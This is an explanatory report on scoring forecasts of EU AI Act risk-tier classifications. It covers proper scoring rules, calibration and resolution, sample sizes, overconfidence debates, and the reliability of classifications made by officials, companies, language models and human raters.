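Another objection, from Galdran, is that the ranked probability score favours symmetrical forecasts. If there are three tiers and the middle one is right, a forecast of 30%, 40% and 30% scores 0.090, which is better than the 0.1025 for a forecast of 45%, 50% and 5%, although the second forecast was more confident in the right tier. He proposes adding up the absolute differences between the running totals and squaring the sum, which reverses the order of the two forecasts.

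That remedy makes the score improper, meaning that a forecaster can expect a better score by misreporting her beliefs. Suppose she thinks all three tiers are equally likely. Under Galdran's version, where lower is better, she expects 0.204 if she reports that belief and 0.167 if she instead puts 100% on the middle tier. Under the ordinary ranked probability score, she expects 0.222 for the honest forecast and 0.333 for the false one. The ordinary version is the better choice because its symmetry is a less serious fault than rewarding false forecasts.

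Another difficulty with risk tiers is that the ranked probability score treats every step between neighbouring tiers as the same size. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) describes ordered categories as ones that people can rank but whose differences they can't quantify. The AI Act's tiers fit this description well. Nobody has established that the step from no duties to transparency duties equals the step from high-risk to a ban, and some legal scholars don't count the transparency duties as a tier at all.

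Hilfiker and colleagues offer a score for partly ordered categories. The scorer draws the tiers as points and links those she considers neighbours, and the score depends on how closely the links connect each tier to the correct one. It equals the ranked probability score before division by K − 1 if she links the tiers in a single line, and a constant multiple of the Brier score if she links every tier to every other. A scorer who thinks "no duties" and "transparency only" are equally far from high-risk could link those three tiers to one another and link "prohibited" only to high-risk, and A and B would then tie again.

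For most logs of a single ranked tier, it is reasonable to report the ranked probability score together with the Brier or log score. The forecaster should choose these scores before seeing the classification. Waghmare and Ziegel warn that different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so a forecaster who chooses afterward can pick the score on which she does best.

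### Separating calibration from discrimination

An average score doesn't show why a forecaster did well or badly. For a yes-or-no question, a method that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973 splits the Brier score into parts that show the reasons.

Suppose the officer asks of 20 scenarios only whether each is high-risk. She writes 90% for ten of them and 20% for the other ten. At the reveal she finds the results in this reliability table, which groups forecasts by the probability stated and shows how often the answer was yes:

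| Stated chance of high-risk | Forecasts | High-risk at the reveal | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 7 | 70% |
| 20% | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| All | 20 | 9 | 45% |

For questions with two answers, forecasters usually square only the error in the probability of "yes", which gives half of Brier's original score. Her average is then 0.205. Murphy's formula divides it as follows:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

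reliability = Σ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − pₖ)²

resolution = Σ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − b)²

uncertainty = b(1 − b)

Of the N forecasts, nₖ give the probability pₖ. The observed share of "yes" answers is fₖ in that group and b, the base rate, across all scenarios.

Reliability measures miscalibration, so a lower figure is better despite the name. The outcomes she forecast at 20% happened 20% of the time, so those forecasts add nothing. The outcomes she forecast at 90% happened only 70% of the time, and these were half of her forecasts, so her reliability is 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.020.

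Resolution measures how well she separated high-risk tools from the rest, and higher is better. The base rate is 45%, and the observed shares in her two groups, 70% and 20%, are each 25 points from it, so her resolution is 0.25² = 0.0625. It would have been zero if high-risk tools had been equally common in both groups.

Uncertainty depends only on the collection of scenarios, and here it is 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475. It is greatest when half the answers are yes and zero when all the answers are the same. The three parts combine to give 0.020 − 0.0625 + 0.2475 = 0.205.

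A forecaster who wrote 45% for every scenario would score 0.2475, with perfect calibration (a reliability of zero) but no resolution. The officer's score is about 17% better because her ability to tell the scenarios apart improves it more than her overconfidence worsens it.

Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, shows that the parts can also be calculated by comparing scores. Replacing each of the officer's forecasts with the share observed in its group, so that every 90% becomes 70%, improves the score from 0.205 to 0.185. This improvement of 0.020 is the reliability term. The resolution is 0.0625, the gap between 0.185 and the base-rate forecaster's score of 0.2475.

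The two faults need different remedies. Zhu and Ebert, in teaching material on weather forecasts, explain that statistical adjustment can correct poor reliability but can't improve resolution. If the officer's 90% forecasts have consistently come true 70% of the time, a colleague can read her 90% as 70%. But adjustment can't separate two tools she gave the same probability. To tell them apart, she has to learn more about the tools or the rules.

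The forecaster who wrote 45% every time could only have known that base rate after the reveal. If he had guessed 30%, he would have scored 0.27. Siegert also warns that the base rate is often a poor benchmark, because a better fallback may be easy to find. For the AI Act, one fallback is to write a high probability whenever a tool's purpose appears on the list of sensitive uses and a low one otherwise. If that rule scored 0.15 on the same scenarios, the officer's judgement would have added nothing to it.

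Scores from different collections of scenarios aren't comparable either. In a collection where only 10% of the tools are high-risk, someone who forecasts 10% every time scores 0.09, which looks far better than the officer's 0.205 but takes no skill. Two forecasters should work through the same scenarios before anyone compares their scores.

The method also works badly if the forecaster uses too many different probabilities. If all 20 of her forecasts had been different, each group would have contained one scenario, with an observed share of either 0% or 100%. Correcting the forecasts to those shares would have produced a perfect score, so her measured resolution would have been the highest possible whether or not she had any skill. She can avoid this by using a few fixed levels, such as 5%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 95%.

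*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends this kind of split to every proper score, so a team that prefers the log score can still separate calibration from discrimination.

### How many forecasts are enough

Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will rarely have a reliability of exactly zero. If high-risk tools made up 90% of the officer's first group and 20% of her second in the long run, her reliability over 20 forecasts would still average 0.0125 because of chance. More than half of her 0.020 could therefore be noise. When a calibrated forecaster gives each of ten tools a 90% chance of being high-risk, seven or fewer will turn out to be high-risk about 7% of the time.

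For the same reason, the improvement calculated from a short log is likely to be too large. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* reports that splitting the score of a sample overestimates how good the forecasts could become after recalibration. The officer shouldn't expect her next 20 forecasts to score 0.185 just because she now writes 70% instead of 90%.

The same difficulty affects the hit rate. Suppose she gives her favoured tier 80% in each of 20 scenarios and is right in 13, three fewer than she expected. A calibrated forecaster would get 13 or fewer about 9% of the time, so a 65% hit rate here isn't clear evidence of overconfidence.

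If she is right in 52 of 80 scenarios, the hit rate is still 65%, but the evidence is much stronger. The standard error of the hit rate, which measures how much it typically varies by chance, is √(0.8 × 0.2/80), or about 4.5 percentage points. Her hit rate is 15 points, or more than three standard errors, below the stated 80%. A calibrated forecaster would get 52 or fewer right in about one of every 800 such logs.

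| Forecasts made at 80% | Standard error of the hit rate | Rough range for a calibrated forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.9 points | 62% to 98% |
| 80 | 4.5 points | 71% to 89% |
| 320 | 2.2 points | 76% to 84% |

The ranges cover about two standard errors on either side. Halving the standard error takes four times as many forecasts, so smaller faults are hard to detect. If she states 80% and her true hit rate is 70%, she needs roughly 140 forecasts at that level to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap by the usual statistical standard. Few firms will have that many AI systems to classify, so most will have to use published examples, pool forecasts from several people or accept a rough answer.

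These calculations also assume that the scenarios are independent, which is often untrue of risk tiers. If the officer misunderstands how the Act treats recruitment software, she may get every recruitment tool wrong. In an extreme case, her 20 scenarios might form four groups of five, with her forecasts in each group either all right or all wrong. A calibrated forecaster would then have ten hits or fewer 18% of the time, compared with about 0.3% if the scenarios were independent. Scenarios from many parts of the law give a fairer test than 20 variations on one product.

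### Is apparent overconfidence real?

Even a large log that shows overconfidence can be misleading. Since the 1990s, psychologists have disputed how much of the overconfidence seen in experiments comes from people's judgement and how much from the way researchers choose questions and analyse answers.

One explanation is random error. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu argued in 1994 that people whose underlying judgement is sound could look overconfident simply because the numbers they write down vary from one occasion to the next. In a hypothetical log of 200 scenarios, 50 have a 10% chance of being high-risk, 100 have a 50% chance, and 50 have a 90% chance. The officer judges every chance correctly but sometimes writes down a different number. She writes 50% for a fifth of the scenarios at 10% and a fifth of those at 90%. Of the scenarios at 50%, she writes 90% for a fifth and 10% for another fifth.

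She then has 60 forecasts at 90%. For 40 of them, 90% is the right probability, and about 36 of those tools turn out to be high-risk. The other 20 should have been forecast at 50%, and about ten of those tools turn out to be high-risk. In total, about 46 of the 60 are high-risk, or 77%, so she looks overconfident by 13 points. Her 10% forecasts are off by the same amount, since 23% of those tools turn out to be high-risk. Her average forecast is still 50%, which matches the overall share of tools that are high-risk.

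Sorting the same data by the true chance gives the opposite impression. She wrote 82% on average for the 50 scenarios that really had a 90% chance, which looks too cautious. Erev and his colleagues used this reversal to argue that researchers couldn't infer a bias in people's judgement directly from either way of sorting.

The officer's 90% forecasts come true only 77% of the time, and anyone who acts on them will be let down equally often whether her errors are random or she consistently exaggerates. But the cause affects the remedy. If her errors are random, averaging two forecasts that she makes on different days should bring her closer to the truth. If she consistently exaggerates, the average will be exaggerated too. She can check by forecasting some scenarios twice, a few weeks apart, before seeing the classification. Large differences between her two answers point to random error.

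A second explanation is that the choice of questions makes people look overconfident. People tend to look overconfident on hard sets of questions and less so, or even underconfident, on easy ones, a pattern called the hard-easy effect. Peter Juslin argued that experimenters often pick questions on which generally useful clues are misleading. People who rely on those clues then do worse in the experiment than they would in everyday life, and researchers mistake the difference for overconfidence.

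Worked examples of legal classification can have the same problem. Suppose 80% of recruitment tools on the market are high-risk, and the officer gives an 80% chance of high-risk whenever she recognises one. She is calibrated for the market. But people who write guidance like to explain exceptions, such as software that only schedules interviews. If half the recruitment tools on a page of examples are exceptions, only half will be high-risk, and she will look overconfident by 30 percentage points. If all of them are standard cases, she will look underconfident by 20.

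If Juslin's explanation is right, overconfidence should largely disappear when researchers draw questions at random from a natural set. Critics replied that some of it remains even then, and that the amount depends on the type of question and the person answering. A log of tricky examples therefore can't establish how overconfident someone would be on ordinary products, though the dispute doesn't show that people are well calibrated. The best test is a random sample of the systems a firm uses or sells.

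Part of the hard-easy effect can also be arithmetic. Suppose a calibrated forecaster writes 80% for 100 scenarios and gets 80 right. If she later calls the 20 she missed "hard" and the rest "easy", she will appear overconfident by 80 points on the hard ones and underconfident by 20 on the easy ones, though she has only sorted her results by luck. Less extreme versions happen whenever someone uses the same answers both to define difficulty and to measure overconfidence. To avoid this, she can have a colleague mark the difficult scenarios before the reveal, or define difficulty by how often other people got each scenario wrong.

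All these analyses treat the classification itself as correct. Where it isn't, an accurate forecaster will lose points, and she too will look overconfident.

### Overlapping categories

Scoring rules for several tiers don't work when duties overlap, so the forecaster should score her yes-or-no forecast for each duty separately, using the binary Brier or log score.

Suppose the officer gives the ranking tool a 90% chance of being high-risk and an 80% chance of carrying transparency duties. The tool is then classified as high-risk, but it has no transparency duties because it never interacts with applicants. Her Brier scores are 0.1² = 0.01 for the high-risk forecast and 0.8² = 0.64 for the transparency forecast. She should keep a separate reliability table for each duty, because the average, 0.325, would not show that she understood one rule but not the other.

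Wheatcroft makes a similar point about bets on yes-or-no outcomes in football. Someone who uses a forecast only to bet against an away win should score it on that question alone, since a forecaster may be good at predicting away wins but poor at telling home wins from draws. A firm that mainly needs to know whether to hire a compliance team should likewise look first at how well the officer has predicted whether deployments would be classified as high-risk.

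Averaging over all the duties also lets easy questions make a forecaster look more skilled than she is. If she adds "Is it prohibited?" for every tool and always answers 1%, she will score 0.0001 on nearly all of them, and her average will improve. A team that wants a single figure should fix the list of questions in advance and compare each forecaster with the base rate on every question.

Separate forecasts don't determine the probability that both duties apply. With 90% for the first duty and 80% for the second, that probability could be anything from 70% to 80%. If the combination matters, perhaps because the firm can afford to meet one set of duties but not both, the officer can instead forecast four outcomes: neither duty, transparency only, high-risk only, and both. Exactly one of these must be true, so her probabilities add up to 100% again. The ordinary Brier and log scores then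 work unchanged, but the ranked probability score doesn't, because "transparency only" and "high-risk only" have no natural order.

The same approach suits developers' capability thresholds. A forecaster can give separate probabilities that a model will cross a company's thresholds in cybersecurity and in biology, and score them separately. If the company has two thresholds in one area, such as High and Critical, they form an order, so she can forecast "below High", "High" and "Critical" as three tiers and use the ranked probability score.

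## How reliable the classifications are

How much a wrong classification matters depends on what the compliance officer set out to forecast. If she recorded in her log that she is predicting the help desk's answer, she should score her forecast against that answer, even if a court would disagree with it, and allow for the help desk's mistakes in her probabilities. If she wants to know how well she understands the law, those mistakes distort her results.

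### The effect of a wrong classification

Suppose there are four tiers. The officer gives her favoured tier a 90% probability each time, and that tier is legally correct 90% of the time, so she is perfectly calibrated. The classification is correct 85% of the time. Her mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's, and both are spread evenly over the three wrong tiers.

The forecaster and the classifier are both right in 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5% of cases and make the same mistake in another 0.10 × 0.15 × 1/3 = 0.5%. They therefore agree in 77% of cases, so her 90% confidence looks 13 points too high.

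Out of 100 forecasts, 23 don't match the classification. On average, the forecaster is right and the classification is wrong in 13.5 of these, the classification is right and the forecaster is wrong in 8.5, and both are wrong in 1. Blaming the forecaster for every mismatch would therefore be unfair more than half the time.

| Forecaster's stated and true accuracy | Match rate if classifications are 95% right | 85% right | 70% right |
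|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58% | 53% | 46% |
| 80% | 76% | 69% | 58% |
| 90% | 86% | 77% | 64% |

The distortion grows with the forecaster's confidence. When 85% of the classifications are right, a calibrated forecaster looks overconfident by 7 points at 60% and by 13 points at 90%. A reader of her reliability table could wrongly conclude that she exaggerates most when she feels sure.

A team that knew how accurate its classifications were could correct for this. If the classifications are 85% right, the forecaster's true accuracy is (match rate − 0.05)/0.80. If she states 90% confidence and her forecasts match the classifications 70% of the time, her true accuracy is about 81%, so she is overconfident by 9 points instead of 20.

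However, the correction needs a good estimate of how accurate the classifications are. If a lawyer checks 50 of them and finds 85% correct, the true figure could plausibly be from 75% to 95%. A match rate of 77% would then be consistent with a forecaster who is right 81% of the time or one who is always right.

Random mistakes do less harm to comparisons between forecasters. With the same classifications, a forecaster who is right 80% of the time would match 69% of them, compared with 77% for the officer. The officer's lead shrinks from ten points to eight.

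Related mistakes are harder to deal with. Suppose the officer and the classifier both learned the rules from the same misleading article. If the classifier shared every one of her mistakes, they would agree 95% of the time and she would look underconfident. If they never made a mistake on the same scenario, they would agree 75% of the time. A high match rate can therefore mean either that both understand the law or that they misunderstand it in the same way.

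### Official examples

For the AI Act, the obvious source of classifications is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which list examples of systems that are and aren't high-risk. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026. Businesses could suggest changes until 23 July, according to a summary by the law firm Osborne Clarke, *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026). On 20 November, Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reported that the Commission still hadn't adopted a final version.

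The examples could change, because the European Commission describes them as an incomplete list that it may update. Even the final version won't bind the courts. The high-risk rules don't start to apply until December 2027, so judges have had little chance to confirm or reject the examples, and nobody can give an error rate for them. The examples are good evidence of the Commission's current view but weaker evidence of what the law requires.

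Osborne Clarke notes that the draft interprets the test for AI in regulated products broadly, so the test covers more systems than businesses may have assumed. The exception for minor tasks could also be narrower than many providers expect. Even a forecaster who knows the Act may share these expectations and so miss some of the draft's classifications, though those forecasts could still prove right if the Commission changes its position after the consultation.

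The examples also depend on details that a short scenario may leave out. According to Data Protection Report (2026), a legal blog, software that writes job descriptions may qualify under the draft for the exception as a narrow procedural task if a recruiter has already listed the tasks and qualifications. It doesn't qualify if it works out the necessary qualifications from a general description of the job. Similarly, software that assigns work is high-risk if it does so by how responsive each worker is to customers, but not if it does so by location or availability.

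Sometimes the missing detail is in the provider's advertising. Under the draft, a general-purpose tool counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for a wide range of uses and doesn't consistently exclude the high-risk ones. A ban in the terms of service isn't enough if the provider's examples promote those uses. Two products with identical software could therefore belong in different tiers.

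Even a clear official answer may not match one of the four tiers exactly. The draft puts CV parsers, which extract information from CVs, under the exception, so they aren't high-risk. But their providers must still document why the exception applies and register the system, so "no specific duties" describes these systems only roughly. A team should decide how to record exempt systems before anyone makes a forecast.

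Classifications also go out of date. For example, the Omnibus's new ban on non-consensual intimate images starts on 2 December 2026, so "prohibited under the AI Act" is the correct classification for an app that "undresses" people in photographs only from that date.

### Classifications made by companies

A company's own list of AI systems has more realistic scenarios than a page of worked examples, but its classifications are less authoritative. The AI Act leaves the initial assessment to the provider, under the supervision of national authorities. Schnitzer and colleagues point out that the EU's rules for medical devices also sort products into risk classes, but have detailed criteria and decades of practice behind them. Companies applying the AI Act have few precedents to consult.

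Some systems may not have a single right tier. Schnitzer and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of biometric identification that found some uses didn't clearly fit one category. They also knew of no systematic study of how well existing online classification tools worked. Two legal experts checked the logic of Schnitzer and colleagues' own questionnaire, but a practitioner who misunderstands one question can still get the wrong tier.

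### Language models as classifiers

A language model can cheaply classify hundreds of scenarios, which would ease the shortage of cases that makes calibration hard to measure. However, the published tests have used older models, whose mistakes weren't random.

In *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*, Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues (2026) used a language model, gpt-oss-120b, to write 339 scenarios. Each tier had its own prompt, which contained the relevant legal text and asked for scenarios belonging to that tier. They treated the tier named in the prompt as the correct answer. They then tested a medium-sized model, mistral-small3.2, using software that looked up relevant articles of the Act and gave them to the model along with each scenario.

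| Tier in the benchmark | Scenarios | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 70 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| High-risk | 86 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Limited risk | 84 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Minimal risk | 99 | 0.97 | 0.29 | 0.45 |

Precision for a tier is the share of scenarios the model put in that tier that belonged there. Recall is the share of scenarios belonging to the tier that the model put there. F1 combines the two and is low if either is low. The model did well on the top two tiers but recognised only 29% of the minimal-risk scenarios. It labelled most of the others limited risk.

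Overall, the model got 71% of its answers right. If the benchmark's labels are correct, a forecaster who always knew the right tier would therefore disagree with the model on 98 of the 339 scenarios. The published rates imply that she would appear to have chosen too low a tier in at least 79 of them. A forecaster who put every minimal-risk scenario one tier too high but got everything else right would match the model at least 78% of the time, and so would appear to be the better forecaster. Random classification errors wouldn't favour the worse forecaster in this way.

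The benchmark's labels also have problems. One scenario, labelled prohibited, describes a hidden-audio platform that nudges shoppers towards expensive products "without their conscious awareness". The Act bans certain techniques that work beyond a person's consciousness, so the description almost states the legal test. A real company is unlikely to describe its product that way, so the F1 of 0.87 probably overstates performance on ordinary product descriptions. The researchers acknowledge that another scenario, about manipulating social media to influence voters, could be either high-risk or prohibited, and they say legal experts still need to validate the scenarios.

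The lower-tier classifications are even more doubtful. The researchers based limited risk partly on Article 10, which sets data requirements for high-risk systems. They also described limited-risk systems as operating in or near critical fields without posing significant harm. But the Act's transparency duties depend on factors such as whether a system interacts with people or generates images. A forecaster who applied the Act correctly could therefore predict a different tier from the benchmark's label.

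The question given to the model may also have contributed to its mistakes. It required a rationale covering privacy, potential misuse and the effect on civil liberties, none of which separates the lowest two tiers in law. The practitioners in Schnitzer and colleagues' study also made mistakes because they considered misuse. The low scores may therefore reflect the labels and the question as much as the model's ability.

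Agreement between a language model and human assessors was much higher in *Atlas of AI Risks* (Bogucka, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2024). The model generated 138 uses of facial recognition and sorted them by risk under the AI Act, and its labels matched the human ones for 90% of the uses. However, three compliance experts labelled only 18 of the uses, and the researchers labelled the other 120 themselves after studying the Act.

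Some of that agreement would have occurred by chance. The final labels were 10 unacceptable, 66 high-risk and 62 limited or low risk. Two people assigning labels at random in those proportions would agree on about 44% of uses. Researchers correct for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If the model used the labels in similar proportions, that gives (0.90 − 0.44)/(1 − 0.44), or about 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

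In all 14 disagreements, the human assessors found too little information to choose a label, and the model chose low risk. The officer might read one of these descriptions and split her forecast evenly between high-risk and no specific duties because a crucial fact is missing. If the model chose the low tier, a colleague who had confidently guessed "no specific duties" would score better than she did, although neither could have known the answer.

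This model placed uncertain cases too low, while the one in Davvetas and colleagues' test placed minimal-risk cases too high. A team therefore can't assume that language models are generally too cautious or too lenient. It has to test the model it plans to use on each tier separately.

*Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026) describes a newer test that relies mainly on questions written and reviewed by experts. One question is which parts of the Act determine the classification of a system that a contractor licenses, retrains on local data and puts into service under its own brand. Expert answers are a better standard than labels taken from a prompt, but this test applies the law as of 1 May 2026, so it leaves out both the Omnibus and the Commission's draft guidelines. A model could lose marks for correctly including the new ban on "undressing" apps.

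### Human raters

Better evidence on human raters comes from software security, where specialists routinely sort vulnerabilities into severity levels. Many use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). They answer eight questions about a flaw, such as whether an attacker can exploit it over a network, and a formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10. Scores up to 3.9 are low severity, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 or more critical.

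The answers vary a great deal. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 196 people who had used CVSS for an average of 6.5 years. Each rated four flaws. In one, an attacker plants malicious code in a web page, and the code runs when somebody visits the page. Raters had to judge whether anyone besides the attacker must do something for the attack to work. Under the official guidance, visiting the page counts, but only 58% of the raters answered that way.

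A single such answer can change the severity level. Suppose an attacker can exploit a flaw of this type over the internet without logging in, the attack affects other components, and the damage is limited. The formula gives 6.1 (medium) if a victim has to do something and 7.2 (high) if not. Similarly, a recruitment tool's tier under the AI Act can depend on whether it materially influences who gets hired.

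Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of the same flaws again, and 68% of them gave a different severity level to at least one. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) changed, with 27 rising and 24 falling. If every rating had the same independent 43% chance of changing, about 68% of people would change at least one of their two, so the result doesn't suggest that a careless minority made most of the changes.

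Wunder and colleagues found that raters who consulted the official CVSS documents while rating were more accurate, but years of experience with CVSS had no noticeable effect. About 30% of the raters had never read those documents. A firm choosing someone to classify its AI systems might therefore gain more from requiring them to consult the rules as they work than from choosing the most experienced person.

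Wunder and colleagues deliberately chose questions and flaws that experts had found troublesome, so their results probably overstate how inconsistent ordinary ratings are. For the second round, they also chose some flaws because people had disagreed about them in the first. But they also describe an earlier survey of 384 people by Holm and Afridi, who chose most of the flaws at random. In that survey, 38% of ratings differed in severity from those in the US government's vulnerability database. The database isn't infallible, though, and some of Wunder and colleagues' participants complained that its ratings don't strictly follow the guidelines.

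Raters can also choose their answers to get the score they want. One participant admitted choosing an answer arbitrarily to force a low score. A classification produced this way reflects the rater's intuition about the risk, even though a formula was used to calculate it. If the officer's forecast matches it, that shows only that her intuition agrees with the rater's.

### Making classifications more reliable

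The simplest remedy for random mistakes is to have several people classify each scenario independently. Suppose three raters are each right 85% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated and spread evenly over the wrong tiers. At least two will choose the right tier in about 94% of cases, all three will disagree in about 4%, and a majority will choose the same wrong tier in about 2%. If the team sets aside the cases without a majority, the calibrated officer who states 90% will match the classification in 88% of the rest, so she will look overconfident by 2 points instead of the 13 with a single rater.

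Extra raters don't help when most people misunderstand the same rule. Wunder and colleagues asked participants what the "availability" question in CVSS covers. Under the official guidance, it covers the performance and operation of the affected component, not the availability of its data. Only 38% of participants gave that answer, and 57% included the data. A larger panel of similar people would have been more likely to reach the wrong answer. Raters should therefore cite the passage they rely on, so that someone can check even a unanimous answer against the text.

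Raters also need the option of answering "cannot be determined" and naming the missing fact. Otherwise they have to guess, as the model in Bogucka and colleagues' study did with its 14 uncertain uses. The "out of scope" result in Schnitzer and colleagues' questionnaire doesn't meet this need, because it means the Act doesn't apply. When raters can't determine a tier, the scenario's author can add the missing fact, and the officer can make a new forecast for the revised scenario.

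The team should report how many scenarios it sets aside this way, since the remaining ones are likely to be easier than average.

Raters disagree on some scenarios even when the scenario is complete, because the law is unclear. The team can then score forecasts against the share of raters who chose each tier. In the Brier score, these shares replace the 1 for the right tier and the 0s for the others. The best forecast for a tier is then the share of raters the forecaster expects to choose it.

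Suppose seven out of ten raters call a tool high-risk and three put it in the lowest tier, which carries no specific duties. The officer gave the tiers 12%, 25%, 60% and 3%, from lowest to highest, while a colleague put 95% on high-risk and 5% on the lowest tier. The colleague does far better when only the majority's answer counts, scoring 0.005 to the officer's 0.238 (lower is better). But the officer does slightly better against the full spread of ratings, with 0.106 to 0.125, because the colleague gave only 5% to an interpretation that three raters accepted.

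With this method, though, a 60% forecast means that she expects 60% of raters to choose that tier, so she can score well by knowing which mistakes raters usually make. The method suits questions on which competent lawyers disagree, but not the "availability" question, which has an official answer that most people got wrong.

Forecasters need a way to appeal classifications they think are wrong. If the reviewer can see the forecast, anchoring may lead them to side with the forecaster. The reviewer should therefore receive only the scenario and the rules, without the forecast or the original classification.

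The appeals should also include some cases in which the forecast and the classification agreed. Otherwise, the reviewer will know that someone has objected to every case, and the team will miss the mistakes that the forecaster and the classifier share. For example, if the officer disputes 23 classifications, a colleague can add 23 randomly chosen matches and send all 46 for review in random order. The team then corrects any classification the reviewer shows to be wrong, including those that had counted in the officer's favour. If the reviewer overturns several of the matches, the team should have the remaining matches reviewed too.

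## How accurate unaided risk judgements are

Forecasters make mistakes, as classifiers do, and a small experiment at Delft University of Technology gives some idea of how many. For *Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach*, Hanif, Constantino Torres and colleagues (2024) asked 16 people who worked with AI, seven of them with a legal background, to sort AI systems into the four tiers of the draft AI Act. Each person classified four systems without help, then four others with a decision tree that led to a tier after up to 12 questions. The researchers rotated the systems so that eight people judged each one without the tree and the other eight with it.

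The researchers sent everyone the relevant articles of the draft beforehand and gave them time to reread the material just before they started, so the answers without the tree weren't based purely on intuition. Some people probably relied on intuition anyway, since one participant with a legal background classified four systems in 57 seconds. Those who already knew the draft averaged 74 seconds per system without the tree and 132 seconds with it, which suggests that they recognised answers more than they worked them out.

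### Accuracy and agreement in the Delft experiment

Four of the systems were clear cases that the draft Act covered, one for each tier: a spam filter (minimal risk), software that recognises patients' emotions (high-risk), remote biometric identification of political protesters (prohibited) and a system that converses with people (limited risk). Without the tree, participants chose the right tier 65.6% of the time. Someone who gave the same answer to all four would have scored 25%.

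| Group | Tree? | Right on clear cases | Agreement, clear cases | Agreement, hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal background | No | 10 of 14 (71.4%) | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| Legal background | Yes | 11 of 14 (78.6%) | 0.43 | 0.12 |
| Other backgrounds | No | 11 of 18 (61.1%) | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Other backgrounds | Yes | 12 of 18 (66.7%) | 0.45 | −0.03 |
| Everyone | No | 21 of 32 (65.6%) | 0.32 | 0.23 |
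| Everyone | Yes | 23 of 32 (71.9%) | 0.44 | 0.09 |

The numbers are very small. With 21 right answers out of 32, the true rate for people like these could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 80%. The tree's advantage is only two answers, and everyone used it second, after practising on four other systems. The lawyers' lead is just as uncertain, because one more mistake would have cut their unaided accuracy from 71% to 64%. The rotation also gave the lawyers different cases in the two halves. Two of the seven judged all four clear cases with the tree, so they supplied eight of the group's 14 answers with the tree and none of its unaided answers.

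The other four systems were cases that earlier authors had described as complicated, such as a device that measures a truck driver's fatigue and plays a sound to keep the driver going longer. These had no authoritative answer, so Hanif and colleagues measured only how much people agreed with one another. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Every value in the table is below 0.67, the usual minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions.

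With the tree, agreement rose on the clear cases but fell on the hard ones. The fall could be noise, but the tree's first question may also explain it: "Does it potentially cause significant harm to fundamental rights and Union values?" One of the lawyers asked in the interview what "significant harm" means. Two people who interpret the term differently can take different branches, and may never reach the more precise questions on which they would have agreed.

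A compliance officer forecasting how a single colleague would classify the hard cases would therefore have had little basis for her forecast, however well she knew the law. Such cases may also be common. The paper cites an estimate by the Initiative for Applied Artificial Intelligence that about 40% of companies' AI systems are difficult to classify. The 65.6% comes only from easier cases, so it probably overstates how well these people would classify all of a firm's AI systems. But each description was a single sentence, and some participants said they had to make assumptions about the system's purpose, data and context. They might have done better with a full deployment scenario.

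### Misjudging the danger and misreading the rule

The participants' reasons show that people can reach the wrong tier in two ways. They can think a system is more or less harmful than it is, or they can understand its dangers but misunderstand the legal criteria for classifying it.

Everyone who judged speech transcription software with the tree agreed that it would do no significant harm, but they disagreed about whether it interacts with people in the sense that triggers transparency duties. That disagreement was about the rule, so more information about how often the software gets a word wrong wouldn't have settled it.

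Nearly half of those who used the tree thought the system that recognises patients' emotions wouldn't significantly breach anyone's rights, and chose limited risk. The rest thought it might, and chose high-risk, which the researchers counted as correct. But the paper lists emotion recognition among the key changes to the high-risk list in the adopted Act, so the people who chose limited risk may have read the draft correctly. If the researchers had accepted both answers, accuracy with the tree would have risen from 72% to roughly 80%.

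Several participants with expertise in ethics tended to classify every system as prohibited. Anyone who always did so would have got one of the four clear cases right. They may have been correct that each system could do harm, but most harmful systems are legal. Their work may also have led them to overestimate the danger. Similarly, when Detmer and colleagues asked surgeons to estimate the death rate across an entire surgical service, those from specialties in which many patients die, such as neurosurgery, gave estimates more than twice as high as those from specialties with few deaths.

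The practitioners at a large company who imagined how somebody might misuse their systems made the other kind of mistake, because the question was about intended use. They could have been right about the misuse and still chosen the wrong tier. Schnitzer and colleagues partly blame the way the Act is written. Its article on prohibited practices describes actions and their outcomes, as laws on compensation for harm tend to do, while its article on high-risk systems describes features of the system. A reader who has just been thinking about outcomes can easily start considering unintended ones.

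Other misreadings came from unclear terms. Practitioners had trouble with "AI system", "direct interaction with natural persons" and, above all, "safety component", which helps to determine whether AI in a regulated product is high-risk. The EU's Machinery Regulation defines that last term differently, so an engineer who knows its definition could apply it to the AI Act, get the wrong tier and never notice. Such mistakes are especially bad for calibration because the engineer has good reason to feel sure.

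In the second part of the same study, 67 other employees used the questionnaire on their own. Twenty-one reported difficulty with particular questions, and nine of them mentioned the one about whether other EU laws require a third-party assessment. To answer it properly, they would have needed to know the scope and procedures of about 20 laws. Participants rated access to an expert as the most helpful support, yet only six opened the expert's contact details. The researchers warn that people who are unsure of an answer may carry on with a wrong one.

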